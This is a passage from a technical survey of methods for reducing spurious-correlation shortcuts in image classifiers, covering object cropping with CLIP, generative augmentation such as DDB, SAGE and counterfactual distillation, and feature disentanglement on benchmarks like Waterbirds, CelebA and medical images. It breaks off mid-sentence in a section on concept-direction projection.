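The label-aided detector picks the crop that gives the correct label the highest probability, which can turn a wrong prediction into a correct one for reasons unrelated to the object. Suppose a picture shows a landbird, but CLIP gives the crop of the bird an 80% probability of "waterbird". Classifying the bird alone would then produce an error, even with a perfect outline. But if CLIP gives a crop of a branch a 60% probability of "landbird", the detector picks the branch, and the picture counts as correct.

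In a two-class task, this procedure fails only when every crop gives the wrong answer. A classifier that guessed at random on each of five crops would score 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

Rubinstein and colleagues were aware of this problem and checked for it on Waterbirds, where the true outlines of the birds are available. In a random sample of 100 images, the label-aided detector chose something other than the bird in five. They also compared several ways of choosing the crop:

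| Crop that CLIP classifies | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|
| None (whole picture) | 83.6% |
| Crop with the most confident prediction | 78.6% |
| Lowest average entropy over five models | 86.8% |
| Label-aided choice | 96.0% |
| True outline of the bird | 96.7% |

The bird's true outline does not depend on CLIP's prediction, so 96.7% is a fair estimate of how well this classifier can do when the bird is cleanly separated from the background. The label-aided figure is close to that, which suggests that using the label inflates the score little on Waterbirds. There is no similar check for the perfect score on UrbanCars.

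Rubinstein and colleagues present the label-aided score as a measure of how well the objects are separated, not as a practical method. It helps locate the source of the errors. On Waterbirds, good masks could add 13.1 points to plain CLIP's score, and the label-free detector achieves about a quarter of that gain. Most of the rest is lost in choosing the crop.

This was hard to predict from a separate test of the detectors. On ImageNet photographs, Rubinstein and colleagues measured how often a crop of the main object scored higher than a crop of something else. This happened 90.1% of the time with the label-aided detector and 89.6% with the label-free one. But a detector has more chances to go wrong when a picture contains several other objects. If each of four distractors independently had a 10% chance of outscoring the main object, the main object would come first only 66% of the time.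 The two detectors' mistakes also have different consequences, since a wrong crop chosen with the label still favours the right answer.

Separating the objects in a picture is now easier than deciding which of them matters. In an UrbanCars picture, a cow and the car are both complete objects, and only the task makes the car the relevant one. Decompose-and-Compose has the same problem with its causal flag, which it sets using group labels from the validation set. Another solution is to label some pictures by hand. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that a few hundred images with labelled patches were enough to train a network to separate foreground from background.

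### Keeping the background when it helps

Erasing the background also removes legitimate evidence. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, proposed a method that classifies both the object and the whole picture and then chooses between the answers. An object detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box k an "objectness" score w_k. A classifier then gives its confidence p_k in its top answer for each box. The method selects the box with the highest product w_k p_k, which requires no label. It uses the answer for that box if

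$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture and p_F is the confidence for the whole picture. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the whole picture.

| Test | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, corrected version, worst group (ResNet-50) | 88.5% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Spawrious, dog breeds on misleading backgrounds (ConvNeXt) | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
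| FungiTastic, mushroom species (ConvNeXt) | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet (SigLIP 2) | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet (SigLIP 2) | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

ConvNeXt is an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same type as CLIP. The 3.6-point gain on Waterbirds shows that a label-free choice can work, but the corrected labels make the results hard to compare with those of other methods.

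In the last three rows, using only the object lowered accuracy. Mushroom species grow in particular habitats, so the surroundings help to identify them. In Hard ImageNet, objects are strongly correlated with their backgrounds, and using the crop alone lowered accuracy by 17 points. Part of that loss comes from poor localization, which Janouskova and colleagues found was the main obstacle on this dataset, so many of the crops probably missed the right object.

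Combining the two answers recovers most of the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures, but lowers accuracy by 11 points on Spawrious, where the background is always misleading. Choosing between the answers by confidence is unreliable there, because a network that has learned a shortcut can be very confident in a wrong answer.

### How much of the CounterAnimals gap is due to background?

Researchers can also use masks to test whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimals, a benchmark of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. The team labelled the backgrounds by hand and sorted the photographs into an easy set of 7,174 and a hard set of 5,926. For instance, the easy set has polar bears on snow, and the hard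 set has polar bears on grass. The difference in accuracy between the sets is meant to measure how much a model relies on backgrounds.

The way Wang and colleagues chose the sets complicates this reading. For each animal, they labeled the background on which a particular CLIP model did best as easy and the one on which it did worst as hard, and they kept only animals whose two scores differed by more than five points. Anything that made one set of photographs harder could have contributed to the difference. That CLIP model identified 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees, and a vulture among branches may simply be harder to see.

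The model used to select the photographs has a gap of 30.2 points, compared with 9.4 to 24.2 for the other CLIP models in the comparison. The selection probably caused some of that gap. The other models played no part in the selection, so their gaps are better evidence that the hard set is harder for CLIP models in general.

If backgrounds were the whole explanation, erasing them should close the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues found that OCCAM reduced it from 15.0 to 8.5 points with the label-aided detector and to 8.8 with the label-free one. More than half of the gap is therefore left when CLIP classifies the animal alone. The close agreement between detectors also means that the use of the label hardly affects this result. Janouskova and colleagues report accuracies for both sets that allow the same comparison, with boxes in place of outlines:

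| Model | Gap, whole photograph | Gap, animal only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, label-free masks | 15.0 points | 8.8 points |
| ConvNeXt, boxes | 15.6 points | 11.5 points |
| SigLIP 2, boxes | 9.5 points | 7.9 points |

Removing the background may not account for all of the reduction in the gap, because cropping also enlarges the animal. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped each photograph to its centre, ConvNeXt gained 5.1 points on the hard set, compared with 6.0 for crops of the detected object. A central crop also removes some background, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Bounding boxes leave some background around the animal, which may explain why they close less of the gap than masks do.

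Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied this without cropping. They grouped similar patches within each photograph, blocked one group at a time inside a CLIP model, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted class fell. They then checked whether the regions that mattered most lay on the animal or the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but they traced almost the same proportion of errors to the background in each, 6.2% and 7.3%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

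At those proportions, background errors would occur on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, accounting for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. The OCCAM experiment suggests a much larger role for the background. The two methods measure different things, since a background can change a close decision without being the region that contributes most. Both still indicate that the raw gap overstates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds.

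### Training with masks and testing without them

OCCAM has to segment every new picture and then choose among the pieces. Two 2026 papers avoid this by using masks only during training, so that the network learns to represent an object the same way wherever it appears.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, started from the observation that CLIP represents a scene as roughly the sum of an object vector and a background vector. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds, added the vectors for the object and background alone, and compared the sum with the vector for the composite. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. Their method then works in two stages:

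1. Paste the same object onto K random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors. The average, or *anchor*, is approximately

$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}$$

2. Train the image encoder to produce this anchor for the object on any background.

As K grows, the second term approaches the same average background for every object, so it stops helping to distinguish classes. After training, the encoder takes ordinary pictures without masks, and a linear classifier fitted to its features predicts the class.

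The most demanding test used a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, so training included no minority examples. Worst-group accuracy with CLIP rose from 24.5% to 91.8%. Ordinary classification training on the same composites reached 71.4%, so the composites account for much of the gain and the anchors for about 20 points more. The masks do not have to be exact, since plain boxes gave 82.5% in a separate test, compared with 91.6% for true outlines.

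The birds in these composites came from the same photograph collection as Waterbirds, which may have made the test easier. On real photographs from CounterAnimals, again with a perfect correlation in training, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original encoders. Zaazou and Thomas note that the method would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the core object, and that it makes the encoder worse at recognizing backgrounds.

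Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, applied a similar idea to a network that starts from scratch and learns without class labels. LeJEPA is an existing method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to different crops of a picture, while a second term keeps the vectors spread out so that they do not all become identical. Geusen and Konukoglu matched objects instead of whole pictures. For each object k, they averaged its vectors z over all the views in which it appears and penalized each view's distance from that average μ_k:

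$$\ell = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \mu_k - z_{v,k}\rVert^2$$

where v is the view and d is the length of the vectors. Another loss separates each object's patches from the rest of the picture. Finally, they cut objects out and pasted them into other pictures, so that the object was the only thing the views had in common.

Pasting made the largest difference when the task was to recognize the same physical object in new surroundings. Ordinary LeJEPA was 55.6% accurate. Matching objects without pasting gave 51.2%, probably because an object's views still shared a background. Adding the loss that separates patches raised accuracy to 56.2%, and adding pasting raised it to 78.3%. The full method reached 66.7% with masks from SAM instead of human outlines.

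This test used true masks to select each object's patches, although the encoder does not require masks. On ImageNet without masks, the full method reached 57.4%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary LeJEPA. Geusen and Konukoglu trained each version only once. They included no benchmark with a spurious correlation, so the method's effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

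## Replacing the object or the background with generated images

Cutting and pasting only rearranges what the training photographs already contain, so it cannot add new surroundings or change a person's hair colour without swapping the whole hairstyle. A generative model can do both, but its errors and biases can then enter the training data.

### Counterfactual Generative Networks

An early version of the idea predates today's text-to-image models. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built a generator from three networks, one for an object's shape, one for its surface texture and one for the background. A fixed formula combines their outputs:

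$$x = m \odot f + (1-m)\odot b$$

where m is a mask in the shape of the object, f is a sheet of texture and b is a background. During training, all three networks receive the same class label, and their composite has to match a picture from BigGAN, an existing generator. Additional losses keep the three jobs apart. For example, one penalizes the background network whenever a separate model detects a prominent object in its output. After training, each network can receive a different label, which gives pictures such as a rabbit with the texture of a cabbage in a valley. A classifier that learns to name the shape in such pictures cannot rely on texture or background.

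Generated images can separate attributes as well as regions. In a version of Colored MNIST, colour indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Training with generated images that combined digits and colours in new ways raised test accuracy from 35.9% to 95.1%. Generated digits in their usual colours raised it only to 40.7%, so most of the gain came from the new combinations rather than the extra data.

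The gains on photographs were much smaller. On ImageNet-9, the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds narrowed from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but only 1.2 points of that came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds. The other 2.8 came from lower accuracy on same-class backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger concluded that their generated images could change which features a classifier relies on but were not realistic enough to improve its accuracy on ImageNet.

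Later work criticized the design as well as the picture quality. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that a fixed set of networks does not carry over to data with an unknown number of factors. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, adds that building on BigGAN can be computationally demanding. The objection about computation is weaker, since Sauer and Geiger trained their generator in 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, although they started from a pretrained BigGAN. The objection about a fixed set of networks is harder to answer, since Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the split into object and background does not work in complex scenes and in many medical images.

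### How diffusion inpainting works

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that Luo and colleagues describe, the process has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀.
2. During training, the program mixes the grid with random noise ε. The share of the picture that remains, ᾱ_t, shrinks as the step number t rises:

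$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

3. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid, the step number and a text description.
4. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts and removes some of it, guided by the text. Luo and colleagues use 50 rounds. A decoder then turns the grid into a picture.

*Inpainting* applies this process to one region and preserves the rest. If the mask M is 1 on the region to repaint, each round of the method in *RePaint* (2022) combines two sources:

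$$x_{t-1} = (1-M)\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{original}} + M\odot x_{t-1}^{\text{model}}$$

The first is the original picture with noise added to match the current round, and the second is the model's output. Because the model receives the surroundings as input in every round, it can fit the new content to them, which is not possible with a pasted cut-out.

### Diffusion Driven Balancing

*DDB*, short for Diffusion Driven Balancing, repaints the object and keeps the background. It turns a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest:

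1. For each class, learn a new "word" that stands for its appearance. The program inserts a placeholder into a phrase such as "A photo of a [placeholder] bird" and adjusts the vector behind it until Stable Diffusion can reconstruct 20 to 40 example pictures. The generator itself does not change.
2. Select the training images of each class on which the ERM network has the lowest loss. Most come from majority groups.
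3. Find the object with LangSAM, a segmentation model that takes a text prompt such as "animal".
4. Repaint the object using the other class's learned word, and give the picture that class's label.
5. Discard pictures that fail either of two tests.
6. Retrain the ERM network on the original and the new pictures, with extra weight on the new ones.

Both tests in step 5 use the ERM network. The first requires its probability for the *old* class to fall below the average for real training images of that class. A picture that fails has probably hardly changed. The second test uses integrated gradients, an attribution method that follows the network's score f for the *new* class along a straight path from the original picture x to the repainted one x′:

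$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The picture is kept if ρ exceeds a threshold. Integrated gradients summed over all pixels equal the total change in the score. Pixels outside the mask barely change, so ρ is roughly the increase in the new class's score.

Filtering these pictures with a biased network can remove good ones. If the network recognized landbirds by the forest alone, a perfectly generated gull in that forest would not change its scores, and the tests would discard one of the most useful examples. Discarding pictures still helped on all three datasets, so bad pictures were probably a bigger problem than wrongly rejected good ones.

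| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DDB, worst group | DDB without discarding | Share of pictures discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 38% |
| CelebA | 42.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 59% |
| MetaShift | 67.0% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 54% |

Three quarters of the attempts to turn a dog into a cat were discarded, because many MetaShift "dog" photographs contain a tiny dog or none at all, and LangSAM then marks something else. In CelebA, some edits fail because people who are bald or wear hats have little or no hair to repaint, and others fail because the mask includes the face as well as the hair.

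CelebA is also where repainting has the clearest advantage over cutting and pasting. DDB recolours a man's hair in place, and *DDB* shows generated blond people with short, straight hair. This weakens the label's link to hair length as well as to gender. DDB's worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points higher than Decompose-and-Compose's, but its average accuracy was 4.1 points lower, at 87.3%. As with Decompose-and-Compose, part of DDB's gain over ERM probably comes from training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people.

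The learned words also help, but by an inconsistent amount. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% without them, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with words learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 pictures. There is no obvious reason for 30 pictures to work much better than 20 or 40, so some of the variation is probably luck in learning the word or generating the pictures. The reported uncertainty of 0.1 points doesn't include this variation because it covers only three repeats of the final retraining. The headline figure is therefore probably at the upper end of what the method usually achieves.

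The example pictures are also a form of supervision, because they are chosen from minority groups, using either the validation set with its group labels or training images with a high loss. This choice limits the damage from bad masks. If a mask on a blond woman includes her face, a generator using a word learned from dark-haired women will at least replace it with another woman's face. If the word were learned from typical examples, the generator would tend to produce a man's face and restore the correlation. This protection requires data that contains minority examples.

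### Choosing what to generate without group labels

The ERM network's errors can also be used to decide which images are missing. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) starts from misclassified training images. Suppose a network misclassifies a dog on a bed as a cat. An attribution map for the wrong answer, "cat", should highlight the bed. The paper's method, Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis, keeps the highlighted region and uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the rest with the prompt "dog". This produces more images of dogs with beds, and nobody has to identify beds as the problem. To cover different kinds of error, the method first clusters the misclassified images and samples from each cluster.

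| Worst-group accuracy | MetaShift | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| ERM with generated images | 75.3% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 66.2% | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| Just Train Twice with generated images | 78.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |

Using the map to choose the region gave results 4 to 7 points higher than letting Stable Diffusion alter the whole picture. Adding the generated images to Just Train Twice helped little except on MetaShift, the smallest dataset, and Li and colleagues say the method has less effect on large datasets. The method also needs an ERM network that has not memorized its training images.

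SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, clusters the images of each class by their CLIP features, without using masks or model errors. This should group images that share a background or other prominent cue. SAGE then learns a word for each cluster and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to reproduce the clusters. With the fine-tuned model, it generates two sets of whole images. It adds the first set, which favours small clusters, to the training data. It uses the second, which covers the clusters evenly after near-duplicates are merged, to retrain the last layer, as in DFR.

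Luo and colleagues tested these ingredients separately:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only (ERM) | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Adding plain Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Adding images aimed at small clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM, last layer retrained on balanced real images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| ERM, last layer retrained on balanced generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
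| Both generated sets (SAGE) | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The second row shows the risk of adding generated pictures indiscriminately. A prompt that names only the class leaves the choice of background to the generator, whose training pictures probably also show most waterbirds near water. The fourth row used the same clusters as the fifth, but to balance real photographs, so the difference between the two rows shows that generation in the last step added 5 to 11 points. The clusters alone already helped a good deal. SAGE takes a lot of compute, since fine-tuning the generator took about 16 GPU-hours for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA. DDB leaves its generator unchanged, and making and checking its pictures took one hour for Waterbirds and five for CelebA on a faster processor.

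### Repainting the background

The opposite approach keeps the object and changes the background. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) outline each object with a segmentation model and have FLUX.1-Fill, a newer diffusion model, repaint the background four times. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. They then paste the original object back in with softened edges, so that the generator cannot alter it.

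Before learning any labels, the network learns to represent all versions of an object alike. If z_m is the vector for one picture and z_p the vector for another version of the same object, the loss is

$$\ell_m = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_m,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{n\neq m}\exp(\text{sim}(z_m,z_n)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is 0.2 and the sum runs over all other pictures in the batch. Suppose that there are three others, including the second version. If all three are equally similar to the first, the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the second version has a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.5, it falls to 0.24. Because every object appears on the same four kinds of background, the background is of little use for picking out the right partner. Zaazou and Thomas pursued the same goal by averaging an object's vectors over many pasted backgrounds.

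The network then learns the labels with Group DRO, after two epochs in which all groups have equal weight. This stage uses group labels for the training images, and someone must know which backgrounds matter to write the prompts. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on MetaShift. Without the alignment step, it was 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for Group DRO without generated images. The new backgrounds therefore seem to help on Waterbirds only when the network also learns to ignore them. Other training choices mattered even more, as accuracy fell to 87.7% without the two introductory epochs and to 85.8% when all layers learned at the same rate.

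The result on MetaShift is more impressive, because Group DRO alone reached only 67.1% there. Yadav and colleagues also tested the method on images of foxes and wolves from NICO++, a collection of animals and objects in varied surroundings. They kept the test conditions, autumn scenes and dim light, out of the prompts. The method reached 87.4%, but DFR reached 87.3%, and both figures varied by almost four points between runs.

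Their comparison gives DDB much lower scores than *DDB* itself reports:

| Worst-group accuracy of DDB | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in *DDB* | 93.0% ± 0.1 | 81.2% ± 0.2 | – |
| As listed by Yadav and colleagues | 88.4% ± 1.8 | 78.2% ± 2.2 | 80.9% ± 4.6 |

They write in their appendix that the data splits follow DDB's, but not whether they reran the method. A rerun is the most likely explanation. The original work never used NICO++, so at least that figure must be new, and the larger uncertainties also suggest new runs. The lower Waterbirds score is plausible given DDB's own ablations, in which three of the four learned words gave about 90% and leaving them out gave 88.9%. A rerun could also have used different settings or a worse set of generated pictures, but nobody can tell without a description of it. Until someone repeats the experiment and publishes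 the details, the evidence supports a range of about 88% to 93% for DDB on Waterbirds. It does not establish that repainting backgrounds works better than repainting objects.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

All of these methods decide in advance which part of a picture to change, or infer it from clusters or an attribution map. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead lets the classifier's own decisions determine the change. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, repeat the following steps:

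1. For each training image, use a diffusion model guided by the classifier to find a small, realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer. The result is a *counterfactual*.
2. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who judges whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its *original* label.
4. Retrain the classifier and start again.

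The first step reveals when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the easiest way to change its answer is then to change the spurious feature. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell resting follicles from growing ones in microscope images of rat ovaries. The correct way to identify growing follicles is by their additional layer of cells, but they are also usually larger. At first, the edits changed the follicle's size but not its cell layers. Training on these images with correct labels taught the classifier that size does not determine the class, and the edits then changed the cells. Cutting and pasting would not have worked here, because no mask can separate a follicle's size from the rest of it.

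CFKD needs a reliable teacher, but nobody has to know the shortcut beforehand, and the method can work even when the minority groups are empty. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, the classifier's performance dropped to chance level. A human teacher worked well in a simple test, but judging thousands of image pairs by hand is impractical. Most of the experiments therefore used an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. An oracle is useful for research, but someone who already had one could often deploy it instead of correcting the original classifier.

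The teacher's answers also help decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues measure *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. It rises as the classifier learns to rely on the right feature. They use it instead of validation accuracy because the validation set may contain the same shortcut as the training data.

The method is very sensitive to the generator that makes the edits. The following figures are accuracies averaged over the groups. In Square, the brightness of a small square defines the class, and the background's brightness is the shortcut. In Smiling, the shortcut is a copyright tag on portraits. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images in which the hospital's equipment correlates with the diagnosis.

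| Dataset | Original classifier | Edits by ACE | Edits by DiME | Edits by FastDiME | Edits by SCE (used in CFKD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Only SCE helped on all three. Bender and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to searches that do not converge, a bias toward changes that affect few pixels, and a lack of variety. If a generator never edits the background, the teacher cannot correct the classifier's reliance on it.

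### Shortcuts that come from the generator

Generated pictures can create a new spurious correlation while removing an old one. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, point out that diffusion models leave traces by which a network can tell generated pictures from real ones. Suppose that someone tops up every group in Waterbirds to the size of the largest:

| Group | Real images | Generated images |
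|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,314 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 3,442 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2,441 |

The background alone no longer predicts the label. But among pictures with land backgrounds, nearly all the real ones show landbirds and all the generated ones show waterbirds. A network that relied only on traces of the generator would classify 99.2% of them correctly. On real test images, it would make the same mistakes as before.

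Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of generated images can remove this problem entirely if the network can tell generated images from real ones. Adding generated images does not change the real ones, so the background still predicts the label among the real images.

Signs of the effect appeared in SpuCo Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs in typical and unusual surroundings. Networks trained on the real images plus a balanced set of generated ones had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on generated images but only 48.9% on real ones. Attribution maps showed networks attending to flaws in the generated images, such as a dog's paw with three toes instead of four.

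Their remedy is to train the network first on balanced generated images alone and then on real images alone, so that telling the two apart never helps it. This raised worst-group accuracy on real images to 72.6%, compared with 59.6% when training on real images came first. The second stage can still teach the network the original shortcut. Adding Group DRO or a similar method at that stage improved the results by about three points on average across their three datasets.

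DDB and Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis both mix real and generated pictures, and almost all of DDB's generated pictures are minority examples. In DDB's Waterbirds data, a repainted bird on land is nearly always a waterbird, so a network could use signs of repainting to predict the label. DDB's high accuracy on real test images suggests that the network did not depend much on this cue, perhaps because most of each picture is still an original photograph. Neither method's published experiments directly test whether the network relies on signs that a picture was generated.

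The generator's own associations are another source of bias. Qraitem and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion reproduces social stereotypes and sometimes fails to follow prompts for the unusual combinations that a biased dataset lacks. To measure how much balance matters, they generated portraits with the same correlation between smiling and gender as the real ones. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6% with these portraits, 82.3% with balanced ones and 58.9% with no generated portraits. Nearly half of the improvement from balanced portraits therefore came from training on more faces.

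## Separating core and spurious features inside the network

A mask cannot remove a digit's colour or the signs of a patient's sex in an X-ray, because the same pixels contain both the spurious feature and the core one. The two may be easier to separate inside a network. Each layer turns the image into a vector, a list of numbers. Colour may affect some of these numbers, or some combination of them, while shape affects others. Changing only the numbers or combination that colour affects would alter the colour but not the shape, and would not require generating a realistic picture.

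### Swapping the spurious half of a vector

An early method of this kind recombined vectors in much the way that Decompose-and-Compose later recombined images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, trained two encoders side by side, one for a core vector and one for a spurious vector. Two linear classifiers each receive both vectors, joined end to end, and predict the label. The training works as follows:

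1. The spurious encoder and its classifier train with a loss that favours examples they already find easy, so they concentrate on the shortcut.
2. The core encoder and its classifier give each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_s}{\ell_c + \ell_s}$$

where ℓ_s is the spurious classifier's loss on the example and ℓ_c is the core classifier's. If the losses are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 1, it is 0.09.

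3. Each classifier's errors adjust only its own encoder.
4. After 10,000 training steps, the program starts to shuffle the spurious vectors among the examples in each batch.

Suppose sevens are usually red and threes are usually green. Replacing a red seven's spurious vector with that of a green three produces, in effect, a green seven. The core classifier must still predict "seven", and the spurious classifier must predict "three". The method doesn't require anyone to identify colour as the shortcut, but it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

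Lee and colleagues wanted to make minority examples more varied, not just more frequent. In a preliminary test on Colored MNIST, accuracy was 78.0% when minority examples came from a large pool but made up only 1% of each batch. Accuracy was 67.2% when the pool was a fifth as large but supplied half of each batch.

They then used Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ to compare the full method with Learning from Failure, an earlier method that uses the same weights but no swapping. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of objects and animals, and each class usually has its own kind of image damage, such as frost. BFFHQ contains portraits, mostly of young women and old men, and the task is to predict age. Its test set contains only young men and old women.

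| Dataset (minority share in training) | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Swapped vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (1%) | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%) | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| BFFHQ (0.5%) | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

The timing of the swaps mattered. On Colored MNIST, the two encoders reached 74.0% without swapping but only 72.3% when swapping began at the first step, while the vectors still mixed colour and shape. A similar test on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is hard to use because the full method scored 52.3% there but 36.5% in the main comparison.

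The separation was much less convincing on faces. The spurious classifier identified the digit's colour in 98% of Colored MNIST images but the person's gender in only 49% of portraits, which is no better than guessing. The small gain on BFFHQ therefore probably did not come from cleanly separating age from gender.

### A benchmark on medical images

If someone has labelled the spurious feature, a network can learn the split directly. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing so. Their encoder turns each image into four numbers. The first two, z₁, have to predict the diagnosis, and the other two, z₂, have to predict the spurious feature. The loss also penalizes statistical dependence D between the two halves:

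$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

They measured the dependence between the two halves with distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. Distance correlation compares the distances between examples in one half with those in the other. Mutual information is estimated by a second network, and maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of the two halves. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains a single vector so that a second classifier cannot recover the spurious feature from it, and rebalancing, which repeats examples with the rarer combinations of diagnosis and spurious feature.

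The three tasks used shortcuts that don't occupy a region a mask could cut out. In telling handwritten digits below five from higher ones, the shortcut was line thickness. In detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, it was the patient's sex. In detecting drusen, a kind of deposit, in retinal scans, it was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail from the whole image.

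In training, the spurious feature matched the label in 95% of images, and in the hardest test set the correlation was reversed. The first three columns of figures below show AUROC on that test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the vector used for diagnosis, where 50% is ideal.

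| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% | 67% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 93% | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91% | 49% | 82% | 82% |

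Rebalancing accounts for most of the improvement. Adding distance correlation gained only one point on the digits and the X-rays, where results varied by four or five points between runs, but it gained eight points on the retinal scans. The split also removed more of the spurious feature than rebalancing alone, which left sex fairly easy to recover from the diagnostic vector.

Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because the labels are dependent. If two evenly split labels agree 95% of the time, they share 1 − H(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits of information, where H is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no variable. If each half predicted its own label perfectly, the two halves would share at least that much information, so penalizing their dependence works against accuracy. Rebalancing the data removes this conflict. The mutual-information penalty did well without rebalancing, but on the X-rays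 it took 52 minutes to train, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

Maximum mean discrepancy performed worst of the three measures. Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that they apply it in a way that does not measure dependence. It is zero when the two halves have the same distribution, so even two identical halves would incur no penalty.

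The benchmark covers one known shortcut at a time, with a label for every training image. The methods' gains also depend on a strong correlation. On the digits, no method improved much on ERM when the training correlation was 85% or lower.

### Subtracting a concept's direction

Projection can be applied to a network that has already been trained. It assumes that a concept such as "this picture contains a hospital tag" corresponds to one direction in the network's vectors. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the program replaces each image's vector h with

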